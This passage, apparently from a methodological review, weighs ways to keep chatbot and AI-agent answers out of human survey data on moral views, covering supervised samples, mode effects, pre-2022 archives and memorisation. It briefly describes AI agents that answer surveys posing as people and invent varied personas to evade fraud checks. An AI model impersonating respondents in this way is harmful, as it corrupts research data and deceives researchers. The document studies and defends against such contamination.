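The loosest arrangement controls who takes part but not how they answer. A research organisation draws a probability sample by picking home addresses at random, recruits people by post and lets them answer alone online. Outsiders cannot enrol, but invited members can still ask a chatbot for help or have an AI agent answer for them.

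A locked-down browser, like those used in some online exams, takes over the participant's screen and blocks other programs. This prevents copying into a chatbot on the same computer and obstructs most agents, but the participant can still use a separate phone. Westwood calls the locked-down browser "likely a non-starter" for surveys because many people take them on phones, where locking the screen is impractical. In live video proctoring, a person watches the participant through a camera and may notice a second device, but the participant then has to give moral judgments in front of a stranger.

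In a laboratory, the researcher supplies the computer and can ask participants to put their phones away. In a face-to-face interview, the respondent hears each question and answers aloud, with little chance to consult anything. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some interviewers for the European Social Survey (ESS) worked by live video call. *Comparison of ESS rounds 9 and 10* (Lugtig, 2024) counts these calls as face-to-face, but they offer weaker protection against chatbots because the respondent can have another window open.

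| Arrangement | Assisted response | Agentic completion | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random offline recruitment, answering alone online | Open | Closed to outsiders, open to invited members | Many people do not respond |
| Locked-down browser | Closed on that computer, open on a second device | Mostly closed | Excludes many phone users |
| Live video proctoring | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Intrusive |
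| Supervised laboratory | Closed | Closed | Small, local samples |
| Face-to-face interview | Closed | Closed to respondents | The interviewer may influence or invent answers |

None of these arrangements removes absorbed influence.

### The argument for controlled samples

For research that needs very reliable data, Westwood recommends recruiting from address lists or other outside records. He thinks address-based samples are probably immune to the manipulation he demonstrated, because someone who builds an agent cannot get it invited. He also suggests that social scientists reinvest in face-to-face interviews, student samples and administrative records.

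Pew Research Center recruits its own panel this way. Courtney Kennedy, who leads its work on survey methods, explains in Pew's *Q&A* (2026) that cheats have little money to gain from joining it. Someone running five fake accounts on open survey sites could hypothetically earn $30,000 a month. Pew's panel members have one account each, take fewer than two surveys a month and receive an average of $11 per survey, so a cheat would earn about $22 a month. Pew describes offline random samples as "generally immune" to bogus respondents.

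This argument is strong for organised fraud but weaker for assisted responses. Kennedy accepts that panel members could use AI but says the issue is scale. However, a member who asks a chatbot about one difficult question is not trying to earn $30,000. Sehgal and colleagues also found more chatbot help on better-paid studies. Random recruitment does limit the influence of habitual users. On Prolific, the heaviest ChatGPT users raised the contamination rate partly by taking so many studies. If every panel member took the same number of surveys and otherwise behaved like the Prolific workers, ChatGPT would have helped with roughly 0.7% of submissions instead of 1%.

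The economist John List (2026) makes the case for laboratories in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*. He reports that the share of laboratory experiments in the *American Economic Review* has more than halved since 2000. The weaknesses he identifies in online experiments include multiple accounts, submissions made by bots or with a language model's help, the absence of an experimenter, and professional participants who have seen the same tasks many times. He argues mainly against economists who prefer experiments on people who do not know they are being studied, and he does not estimate how much contamination a laboratory would prevent.

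List also identifies a weakness of laboratories that matters especially for moral research. People who know someone is watching them give more weight to what the observer would think. Even if a laboratory stops participants from copying a chatbot's socially approved answers, they may still give such answers because they are being observed.

Gordon told Retraction Watch that abandoning online data for in-person interviews would be "extremely regressive", because in-person samples are typically less diverse and their results generalise less well. Westwood says he is not advocating abandoning online research, and List regards different kinds of experiment as complements. Gordon's objection applies more to a campus laboratory than to a national interview survey. According to the European Social Survey's *Data Collection*, people who complete its questionnaire on their own tend to be younger and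 better educated than those who agree to an interview.

Both sides include people with an interest in the outcome. Gordon works for Prolific, while Van Cappellen, whose *Is online research losing its edge?* (2024) was an early appeal for in-person research, directs a laboratory at Duke University that hosts it. She partly blames chatbot use on low pay, citing minimum rates of $6 on CloudResearch and $8 on Prolific. Her laboratory recruits from the local community as well as from students, which addresses some of the concern about diversity, but a local pool still cannot represent a country's moral views.

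### Cost, sample size and response

Supervised samples are usually much smaller than online ones. In *Individual differences in online research*, McConnell, Hintz and Meyer (2025) gave 15 tests of language and general mental skills to 149 young Dutch people in a laboratory and 515 online. They found no reason to expect people to do worse online, but warned that online participants might look up answers.

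On the invented moral item, people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the model's average is one point above theirs. Samples of these sizes would have standard errors of 0.16 points in the laboratory and 0.09 online. If both groups came from the same population, the online average would typically be closer to the truth until contamination reached about 14%. On the item about releasing rightfully convicted prisoners, people's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.93, so the standard errors would be 0.24 and 0.13 points. But GPT-4o-mini's gap was 5.16 points, so the laboratory average would typically be closer once contamination passed about 4%. A laboratory of this size is therefore a poor replacement for a vetted panel with 1% contamination, but may be a good one for Mechanical Turk.

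Published prices seldom cover the same things. Pew's $11 covers only the payment to the respondent, not the cost of posting letters, persuading people to join and interviewing some of them by phone. Bradley's figure of $8.26 per good respondent is for a different kind of sample. In *Transitioning the European Social Survey to a self-completion data collection approach*, Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece (2025) report that face-to-face costs are high and rising, but they give no price per interview.

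Face-to-face surveys do not consistently get higher response rates either. The European Social Survey achieves between 30% and 40% in most countries where people complete the questionnaire themselves, while its face-to-face rates have ranged from the low 20s to the low 70s. In Cyprus, the rate fell from 54.9% to 14.7% when the survey stopped using interviewers, according to a report by the European Social Survey (2024). In Germany, the rate after the same change was higher than in the two previous rounds.

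Nonresponse can bias a human reference more than chatbot answers do. At a response rate of 35%, nonrespondents would need to differ from respondents by only 0.015 points on the invented item to cause as large an error as 1% contamination.

### Why the European Social Survey is giving up interviews

The European Social Survey (ESS) matters as a human reference for values because it asks large random samples in many countries the same questions, including a standard scale of human values. Its first nine rounds, from 2002 to 2018, used only face-to-face interviews. Nine countries switched to web and paper questionnaires during the pandemic. Round 12 (2025/26) randomly split each country's sample between interviews and self-completion, and Round 13 (2027/28) will use no interviews. The ESS confirmed the plan in a May presentation (European Social Survey, 2026).

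Cost is only one reason for the change. Hanson and colleagues report that response rates have fallen, experienced interviewers are scarce, and fieldwork can last more than a year. In some countries, no agency bids for the work. The survey has also found that answers depend partly on which interviewer asks the questions, and this problem grows when fewer interviewers each question more people.

None of these reasons concerns AI. The survey's General Assembly endorsed the switch in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. The survey, one of the main sources of supervised value data, is therefore moving towards unsupervised answers just as chatbots have become common. Its questionnaire takes about an hour, and Prolific participants used chatbots more on longer tasks. Random recruitment will still exclude outsiders' agents, and in most countries at least 20% to 30% of those who complete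 the questionnaire themselves do so on paper, which a browser agent cannot fill in.

### How far the mode of asking shifts answers

A mode effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked. Lugtig looked for mode effects by comparing the last ESS round before the pandemic with the next one, in eight countries that switched to self-completion and 20 that kept interviewers. In the countries that switched, mean answers to 108 questions shifted by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, ignoring direction. In the others, the average shift was 0.04, so the passage of time explains little of the larger shift.

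The movement was much larger on some questions with a moral or social element. The table also includes job dissatisfaction from Britain's Skills and Employment Survey. The Irish Times' *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (2026) reports that the survey ran interviews and a web survey in parallel in 2024.

| Question | With an interviewer | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish: agree | 72% | 81% |
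| The same question: strongly agree | 36% | 49% |
| Most people can be trusted, 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Dissatisfied with their job | 14% | 23% |

The lower trust and greater dissatisfaction fit the usual explanation that people present themselves and their lives more favourably to another person. In Britain, dissatisfaction measured by interview fell from 17% in 2012 to 14% in 2024, but anyone who had switched to the web survey in 2024 would have reported a rise to 23%.

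The result on gay rights is harder to explain this way. If people hid intolerance from interviewers, agreement should have been higher in the interviews, but it was lower. It is more likely that different people took part in each mode. Neither web nor paper respondents spoke to an interviewer, yet 84% of web respondents agreed with the statement, compared with 75% of paper respondents, which is close to the 72% from interviews. Lugtig also thinks the gap between web and paper most likely arose because different people chose each one, although matching the two groups on age, education and other characteristics removed only a little of it.

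Random assignment does not completely solve this problem. In *ESS round 10 mode experiments in Great Britain and Finland*, Lugtig (2024) analysed samples that the survey had randomly assigned to one mode or the other. People could still decline, and those who refuse an interviewer may not be the same people who ignore a letter. Hanson and colleagues, summarising both of Lugtig's comparisons, report small but notable differences in about 20% of the core questionnaire. The size and sometimes the direction of the mode effects varied between countries, so researchers comparing countries' moral views could not apply a single correction everywhere.

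### Mode effects compared with contamination

To compare these shifts with contamination, a researcher needs a typical gap between people and a model. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) supplies one. Pew had Claude Opus 4.6 imitate American respondents on nearly 300 questions, and its estimates differed from the human results by an average of 12 percentage points. On whether it is acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces, 38% of people said yes, compared with 17% of the imitations. Multiplying a gap by a contamination rate gives the shift:

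| Contamination rate | Shift with a 12-point gap | Shift with a 40-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (ChatGPT histories on Prolific) | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 6% (all failed AI tests on Prolific) | 0.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 16% (automation flags on Mechanical Turk) | 1.9 points | 6.4 points |
| 41% (all failed AI tests on Mechanical Turk) | 4.9 points | 16.4 points |

The 9-point differences on gay rights and job satisfaction are larger than every shift in the table except the last. With an average gap, contamination would have to reach 75% to shift a result by 9 points. Average trust fell by 0.45 points more in the countries that switched than in those that did not. At 1% contamination, a shift of that size would require a gap of 45 points, but the scale only runs from 0 to 10.

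The comparison has weaknesses. Pew gave the model detailed profiles of the people it was to imitate, and a chatbot that a participant consults without such a profile may give answers further from the human average. The 9-point differences are among the larger ones, and they partly reflect who took part, which weighting can partly correct. Even so, researchers who replace a vetted panel with interviews because of a 1% contamination rate could easily introduce a larger error than the one they remove.

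But contamination also tends to make the models that participants use look more human, while mode effects have no such consistent direction. A stable mode effect largely cancels out when a researcher compares two years of interviews, whereas contamination may grow between those years. Lugtig found that mode had almost no effect on the correlations between questions, so interviews remain suitable for studying which moral views go together.

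Researchers can supervise participants without seeing or hearing their answers. In a laboratory, participants can read the questions and enter their ratings on a screen while a researcher, who cannot see their choices, makes sure they use nothing else. An interviewer can hand participants a tablet for the most sensitive questions. Answering privately on a screen also matches how researchers usually test a language model, which receives written questions with no interviewer present.

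An AI interviewer does not replace such supervision. The Irish Times reports that in early trials by the innovation agency Nesta, some respondents used ChatGPT to look up the "right" answers, though Nesta also found that some people considered an AI interviewer less judgmental than a person.

### Interviews that never took place

An interviewer who is paid for each completed interview can save time by inventing some of them. If 20 interviewers are each assigned 50 respondents and one has a language model write all 50 interviews, the contamination rate is 5%, several times the rate in the ChatGPT histories from Prolific. The shortage of experienced interviewers increases the damage one of them can do, because each handles a larger share of the sample.

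High response rates do not prove that interviewing was good. Hanson and colleagues note that the countries where response fell sharply after the switch to self-completion were often those where they already had concerns about the quality of face-to-face work. They do not allege fabrication, but self-completion removes the opportunity for interviewers to fabricate interviews, since the survey's fieldworkers now deliver questionnaires and encourage people to respond without conducting interviews.

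Researchers disagreed about how to detect invented interviews long before ChatGPT. In 2016, Noble Kuriakose and Michael Robbins proposed treating an interview as suspect if it matched another on more than 85% of its answers, and their test cast doubt on many published international surveys. Researchers at Pew replied that honest interviews can match that closely too, especially when the questions offer few answers or most people agree on them.

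The test is more informative for moral ratings than for questions on which nearly everyone agrees. Suppose a survey has 20 unrelated yes/no questions and 90% of people give the same answer to each. Two honest respondents will agree on any one question 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and about 27% of honest pairs will match on more than 85% of the questions. If the survey instead has 20 unrelated moral ratings from 1 to 7, and two people give the same rating a fifth of the time, a match on more than 85% is extremely unlikely to occur by chance, even among the roughly 500,000 pairs in a sample of 1,000. However, people who choose 7 every time will still match one another.

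Language models make fabrication harder to recognise. Someone who copies old interviews with small changes leaves near-duplicates, but an agent like Westwood's can invent a different, consistent person each time. A dishonest contractor would not need an agent that can operate a survey page, because they deliver the finished data file. Keystroke records would not help if the contractor also controlled them. The model's answers to some moral questions might still be suspiciously alike, as they were on the "need for chaos" items, but telling the model to vary them could hide this.

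The audits of online platforms described earlier do not measure this kind of contamination, because the responses they examined came directly from participants. Researchers have begun to address it. The London School of Economics has announced a talk by Konstantin Bogatyrev for 18 November 2026, titled *Detecting AI-generated responses in outsourced survey data collection*.

A researcher who hires a contractor can ask for audio recordings of randomly chosen interviews and independently contact some respondents to confirm that they were interviewed. If 5% of the interviews are invented and every check is conclusive, checking 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If 1% are invented, the same chance requires about 300 checks. The researcher should choose which interviews to check only after the contractor has delivered the data. The contact details should come from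 the original address list, because a contractor who invents a respondent can also supply the phone number of someone who will confirm the interview.

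## The case for judgments recorded before 2022

Researchers who cannot trust new answers can use judgments recorded before 2022. Nobody who rated a moral dilemma in 2019 could have pasted it into ChatGPT or had an AI agent complete the survey. The early date is also the only safeguard against respondents whose own views were shaped by language models. Most of the data are free to download. But the judgments are now less current, and developers have had time to train language models on them.

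### Where to draw the line

In June 2020, OpenAI gave selected developers access to GPT-3, a model that could write passable prose on request. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021 and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Before ChatGPT, an ordinary survey-taker had no free and easy way to get an answer from a capable language model, so a cut-off at the start of 2022 leaves a margin of eleven months.

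The cut-off does not completely rule out the use of GPT-3. A worker with developer access could have used it in 2021, when several companies were already selling writing tools built on it. A researcher who wants to exclude that possibility can stop at May 2020. The earlier date matters mainly for written answers.

Writers on AI often compare data from before ChatGPT with low-background steel. Nuclear explosions from 1945 on released radioactive particles that got into newly made steel, so makers of sensitive radiation detectors looked for older metal, such as the hulls of sunken warships. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) cites a June 2023 essay by the blogger Matt Rickard, "The Low-Background Steel of AI", which applied the comparison to datasets that were filling up with machine-written text. *Lab Babble*, a column in the British laboratory magazine Lab News, likens the release of ChatGPT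 in 2022 to the first atomic bomb in 1945.

The comparison with old steel suits text better than it suits moral judgments. Old steel still works in detectors, but an old judgment may no longer reflect what people think. Lab News also notes that modern steelmaking produces uncontaminated metal. If supervised collection can produce survey answers free of language model output, researchers will have less need for the old judgments.

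### What the archives contain

The World Values Survey has collected answers in more than 120 societies since 1981. Respondents rate how justifiable acts such as abortion and euthanasia are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). National teams draw probability samples of adults, with a minimum of 1,000 per country in the earlier waves, and mostly interview them face to face. In the latest wave, some countries used other methods, such as web and telephone in the United States and web and post in Japan.

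The latest wave also shows why researchers should check the date of each interview. It is labeled 2017–2022, but the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* reports that the final update in April 2024 added Indian data from 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Face-to-face interviewing would make AI-assisted responses unlikely there, but data from 2023 do not belong in a pre-2022 reference.

The General Social Survey, which a research centre at the University of Chicago has run since 1972, covers only the United States. It also uses probability samples. Respondents say, for example, whether they think extramarital sex is always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. Interviewers mostly visited people at home until the pandemic moved the 2021 round largely online. Because both surveys have repeated the same questions for decades, researchers can also use them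 to measure how fast opinion changes.

The other well-known archives contain answers from volunteers or paid online workers. The largest is the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The sample is so large that sampling error is very small. People were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old, with a standard error of 0.08 points. But the researchers warn that the visitors selected themselves and may resemble the "internet-connected, tech-savvy population" more than the public. In the sample's favour, countries culturally closer to the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, also gave answers closer to the American ones (a correlation of 0.49).

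In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) showed workers one-line situations, such as "Punching a friend who stole from me", and asked them to write rules that applied, such as "It is unacceptable to injure a person". Workers then labelled how good or bad the act in each rule was, but the instructions told them to transcribe the rule's judgment rather than give their own. They also estimated what share of people would probably agree. These labels therefore measure what 137 workers believed about social norms, which may differ from their own judgments of the acts.

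*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset. Unlike an opinion survey, the dataset avoids divisive topics such as capital punishment and excludes scenarios on which workers disagreed. It can test whether a model recognises that breaking into a building is normally wrong, but not whether the model reproduces the range of human views.

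*Scruples*, by Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), records how much people disagreed. It contains personal stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with counts of how many commenters blamed the writer, the other person, both or neither. The median story has only eight judgments. If people are evenly divided, a share based on eight judgments has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so the dataset is more useful for averages over many stories than for any single one.

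| Archive | When people answered | Size | Who answered | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 1981–2022, plus India in 2023 | 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories in the latest wave | Probability samples of adults | Ratings and choices |
| General Social Survey | Since 1972 | Usually 1,500 to 3,000 people per round | Probability samples of American adults | Ratings and choices |
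| Moral Machine | From June 2016, published in 2018 | 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people | Volunteers from 233 countries and territories | Choice between two outcomes |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Published in November 2020 | 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations | 137 Mechanical Turk workers, 89% of them white, almost all long-term US residents | Written rules and labels |
| ETHICS | Published in August 2020 | Over 130,000 examples | Mechanical Turk workers in the US, Canada and Britain, plus Reddit posts | Mostly yes/no labels |
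| Scruples | November 2018 to April 2019 (stories) | 626,714 judgments on 32,766 stories, plus 10,000 pairs of acts | Reddit users for the stories, Mechanical Turk workers for the pairs | Who was in the wrong, or which act was worse |

The size of the latest World Values Survey wave comes from GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a German data archive's description of the files.

### Bad data from before chatbots

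An answer recorded in 2018 can't have come from ChatGPT, but it may still be worthless. That summer, researchers noticed a sudden increase in nonsensical answers on Mechanical Turk, and many blamed bots. In *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) checked the IP addresses of respondents to their own past surveys, which were meant only for Americans. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents were either outside the United States or hiding their location. The share had already exceeded 15% in one month of 2015.

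These respondents seem to have been mostly people, not bots, which fits what Litman's team later found in its video interviews. In one of the surveys that Kennedy and colleagues ran, 23.9% of respondents who hid their location failed at least one quality check, compared with 2.8% of those with ordinary American addresses. Including all the suspect respondents made the effects in an experiment about 13% smaller.

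In *The micro-task market for lemons*, Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021) judged 25% to 35% of the data from three Mechanical Turk surveys in 2018 and 2020 to be of dubious quality. Suspicious IP addresses became less common over that period, but joke answers roughly tripled. In the first survey, 5.5% of respondents said they were deaf, more than 14 times the real rate.

Bad answers can also produce false findings. The Association for Psychological Science describes a 2020 online study by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which reported that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent Covid-19. Attempts to replicate the study revealed serious problems with its data.

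Fraud on this scale could distort a human reference more than chatbots do on a vetted panel today. If 25% of respondents had clicked at random on the item about releasing rightfully convicted prisoners, the average would have moved from −1.35 to −1.01. GPT-4o-mini's answers would have to make up about 6.5% of the data to shift it as much. Assuming that 25% clicked at random is close to a worst case, because many of the respondents whom Ahler and colleagues counted as dubious may have answered the substantive questions honestly.

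The moral datasets also went through much more checking than a typical survey. Forbes and colleagues gave workers a paid test, reviewed their early work by hand and kept spot-checking it. Hendrycks and colleagues required workers to pass a qualification test before writing scenarios, and had other workers relabel the scenarios. These steps make mass fraud unlikely, but they favour a small group of diligent workers over a cross-section of the public.

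Some checks for careless answers can also remove honest dissent. For the pairs of acts in Scruples, Lourie and colleagues vetted workers with software that scores reliability by how often workers agree with each other. Someone who clicks at random will score badly, but so may someone with unusual moral views. This matters little for a test of widely shared norms, but a great deal if the reference is meant to show how many people disagree with those norms.

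### Moral drift and missing questions

Moral drift, the real change in a population's judgments over time, varies greatly between questions. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from about 12% in 1988 to about 68% in 2018, or 1.9 percentage points a year. The share who called extramarital sex "always wrong" was about 70% in 1973 and about 75% in 2018, a net change of roughly 0.1 points a year.

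Opinion did not move steadily at these average rates. Disapproval of extramarital sex was higher in the years between than at either end, so a five-year-old figure could be off by more than half a point. Support for same-sex marriage rose slowly at first and much faster after 2004. At its average rate, it would pass 100% by about 2035, so the rise has to slow. A researcher can correct an old figure for drift only if pollsters have kept asking the question, and in that case the newer survey may be the better reference.

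Most opinions probably change slowly. In the comparison of European Social Survey rounds before and during the pandemic, average answers in countries that kept using interviewers shifted by 0.04 standard deviations over two to three years, or about 0.03 points a year on a rating with a standard deviation of 2. Some of the shift was sampling noise, and many of the questions were not about morals, but the figure is a rough guide to ordinary drift.

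Events can change what a question means as well as how people answer it. Awad and colleagues point out that the Moral Machine recorded people's preferences before driverless cars had faced such dilemmas on real roads, and that those preferences may change once people die as a result. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. The Moral Machine is still a good record of what its visitors thought in the late 2010s, which is how its creators hoped others would use it, but it is a weaker guide to what they would accept today.

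Some questions have no pre-2022 judgments to correct. No archive from that period records how ethical people think it is to let an AI agent complete a survey. Archives also lack ratings for new versions of old stories. For example, nobody had rated the release of "rightfully convicted" prisoners before Schröder and colleagues changed the wording of the story. Researchers who rely only on archives will tend to test models on familiar questions, where the models are likely to do best.

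### Models that have seen the answers

A model may match an archive because it learned the published answers in training. Computer scientists call this "data contamination", a term also used for the reverse problem in surveys, where model answers enter human data. Training on an archive's answers affects any test of how well the model represents the people who gave them, but not the archive's value as a record of what those people thought.

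Every archive in the table is older than the models researchers now want to test. Comparing dates is a simple way to check whether a model could have been trained on the human answers. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tested models against human judgments of what ordinary words mean, compared its human data from 2023 with the models' training cut-offs and release dates. Fourteen of its 15 models might have been trained on the data, and the only clear exception was GPT-2, from 2019. The same check on an archive from 2018 or 2020 could not rule this out for any current model. Comparing dates cannot show, though, whether a model did learn the answers.

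Three of the archives, ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry 101, were published partly so that models could learn moral judgments from them. Scruples sets aside 27,766 of its 32,766 stories for training. The other 5,000 are for testing, but they are also public. Models may also have been trained on the original Reddit threads, including the verdicts in the comments.

There is some evidence that models have memorised tests with moral content, though not for these archives. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for questions from a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) and found 66.7% of the philosophy questions it checked and 22.2% of those on moral disputes. When the researchers reworded the questions, the models' accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on ethics, compared with 5.1 on mathematics and 2.1 on history.

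The drop suggests that the models partly relied on familiar wording. But the new wording may also have been harder, and these were exam questions with correct answers, not moral ratings. The web search may have covered few questions per subject, since both shares are multiples of one ninth. The lower correlation that Schröder and colleagues found on reworded moral items is more relevant here, but it may have occurred because GPT-4o-mini misread the new versions, rather than because it had recalled ratings of the old ones.

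Memorisation makes a model appear closer to people than it is, just as contaminated survey data do. Suppose a model's answers are normally δ points from the human average, but it has memorised the exact average for a share *r* of the items. Its mean distance from people across the archive is then (1−*r*)δ, just as contamination of a share ε of the data shrinks the distance to (1−ε)δ. Memorising 10% of an archive therefore reduces the measured distance by as much as using fresh data in which 10% of the answers are the model's own.

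*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using models to rate words, discusses the same problem with ratings of how concrete a word's meaning is ("table" is concrete, "freedom" is abstract). It recommends searching the model's training data for the human ratings and, if they are there, collecting new human ratings for different words. The search is possible only with fully open models, because companies do not publish the training data of commercial ones, and new ratings bring back the risk of contamination that the archive was supposed to avoid.

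Rewording can avoid that difficulty if it keeps the morally relevant facts the same. A researcher might change a story's names, setting and sentence structure but keep who did what to whom, and why. The old human ratings should still roughly apply. If the model matches those ratings much less closely on the new wording, it was probably recalling the old one. Changing "wrongfully" to "rightfully" requires new ratings because it changes what people ought to answer.

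Withheld items offer better protection. If a laboratory collected moral ratings in 2019 and never published them, they are unlikely to be in a model's training data. The laboratory should keep the human answers off the internet and check whether the company that runs the model may train on the questions sent to it. With a public survey, a researcher can calculate averages that have probably never been published, such as the average views of rural women over 60 in one country. The survey's headline results may be in the training data, but the model would have to infer this figure rather than recall it.

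### When an archive is better than fresh data

Contamination moves the average of fresh data by εδ, the contamination rate times the model-human gap. If opinion has moved by *d* points a year, an archive that is *t* years old is wrong by *dt*. The two errors are equal when

ε = *dt*/δ.

In a hypothetical example, opinion moves by 0.02 points a year, the archive is five years old, and the model's average answer differs from people's by 1 point. The archive is then off by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points. Fresh data are off by the same amount if 10% of the answers come from the model, so the archive is more accurate only when that share is higher.

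With the same drift and gap, the formula also shows how old an archive can be and still match a given source. To match the ChatGPT histories from Prolific, which had 1% contamination, an archive would have to be less than six months old, and no pre-2022 archive is. If the 41% of Mechanical Turk responses that were suspect all came from a model, a 20-year-old archive would still be slightly closer than the Mechanical Turk data.

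The break-even rate depends heavily on the question. The table assumes a five-year-old archive. The first three rows use the invented drift, and the last two combine the American trends with the 12-point average gap that Pew found when a model imitated survey respondents.

| Question | Yearly drift | Model-human gap | Contamination at which the errors are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented moral item | 0.02 points | 1 point | 10% |
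| Releasing rightfully convicted prisoners | 0.02 points | 5.16 points | 1.9% |
| Giving one's coat to someone who is cold | 0.02 points | 0.05 points | None: fresh data are always closer |
| Same-sex marriage | 1.9 percentage points | 12 percentage points | 79% |
| Extramarital sex | 0.1 percentage points | 12 percentage points | 4% |

Archives are therefore most useful for questions on which people's views change slowly and models' answers differ greatly from people's. Where views change quickly, even badly contaminated fresh data may be better. Even in the rows that favour an archive, the break-even rate is above the 1% that Sehgal and colleagues observed, so a researcher with access to a well-vetted panel would seldom choose an archive for accuracy alone.

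The formula compares only the errors from drift and contamination, but an archive may also describe the wrong population, contain careless answers or have too few ratings. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses the 400 rules in Social Chemistry 101 that each have labels from 50 workers. Even with 50 ratings, the invented item would have a standard error of 0.28 points, nearly three times the error from either drift or contamination.

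Contamination makes the models that participants use look closer to people than they are, while drift can make a model look either closer or further away. If the true gap between people and a model is 1.0 points, an archive will show it as 1.1 if people have since moved 0.1 points towards the model, or 0.9 if they have moved 0.1 points away. An archive is therefore a useful check on a claim that a model has become more human, provided that the model has not memorised the answers.

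The case for the archive also weakens as it ages. In the invented example, the break-even rate rises by two percentage points a year, so an archive that is better than fresh data that is 12% contaminated when it is five years old will be worse at seven. This calculation counts all change in people's views since the archive was recorded as error in the archive. If chatbot use caused some of that change, a researcher who wants views formed without chatbots would count that part as error in the fresh data. Re-interviewing people who answered before 2022 could help to show how large that part is.

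## The objection that people have absorbed model answers

A participant with no phone in a supervised laboratory can still give an opinion that a chatbot helped form months earlier. If everyday chatbot use changes what people think, better collection methods cannot recover the views those people would otherwise have held.

A small influence on many people can shift the human average as much as contamination does. Suppose a share *u* of respondents use chatbots, and this has moved their average answer a fraction *k* of the way towards the model's. If users and non-users would otherwise have had the same average, the human mean moves by *uk*δ, which is the formula for contamination with *uk* in place of ε. In Sehgal and colleagues' follow-up survey, 63% of Prolific workers used ChatGPT weekly. If those users have moved 2% of the way, the shift is the same as from 1.3% contamination, slightly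 more than the 1% in the ChatGPT histories. If they have moved 10% of the way, it is the same as from 6.3%. The value of *k* in everyday life is unknown, but experiments have measured the effect of a single session.

### Shifts measured within minutes

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment on the trolley problem, run three weeks after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT had sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. Each participant read one of these answers and then judged one of two cases, diverting the trolley or pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop it. The advice influenced judgments in both cases, and in the bridge case most participants agreed with whichever answer they had read. Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference.

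The effect on ordinary readers may be smaller. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice, and who had probably read it more carefully than the rest. Later work supports the general result, with exceptions. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice worked much like an expert's, but some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice.

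A model can also change opinions without giving advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side when suggesting how to continue a sentence. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death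 penalty and voting rights for felons.

People are bad at recognizing this influence. In the trolley experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice, yet their guesses about what they would have thought still followed the advice they had read. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants after the task what they had believed before it, the assistant had shifted those recollections by 14% of a standard deviation. A survey therefore cannot measure absorbed influence by asking people whether a chatbot has changed their minds.

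### Shifts that lasted

None of these results establishes that people would give the same answer on another day. Three studies from 2026 went back to participants later.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that argued from duties (deontology) and another that argued from consequences (utilitarianism). In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again after two more weeks. Harming someone led to a better overall outcome in only some of the dilemmas. By comparing answers to the two kinds, the researchers estimated separately how strongly each person rejected harm and how strongly they favoured the best outcome.

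In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts they had rated above the midpoint and a stricter view of those they had rated below it. Forty-seven participants returned after about two weeks.

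*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. British participants rated policies from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with either an AI or a human persuader. The researchers contacted them again in September 2026, and 2,782 rated the policies once more.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Soon after the conversation | Later |
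|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Difference between the two chatbots' groups in rejecting harm | 0.90 SD | 0.53 SD after two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Difference between the groups in favouring the best outcome | 0.98 SD | 0.73 SD after two weeks |
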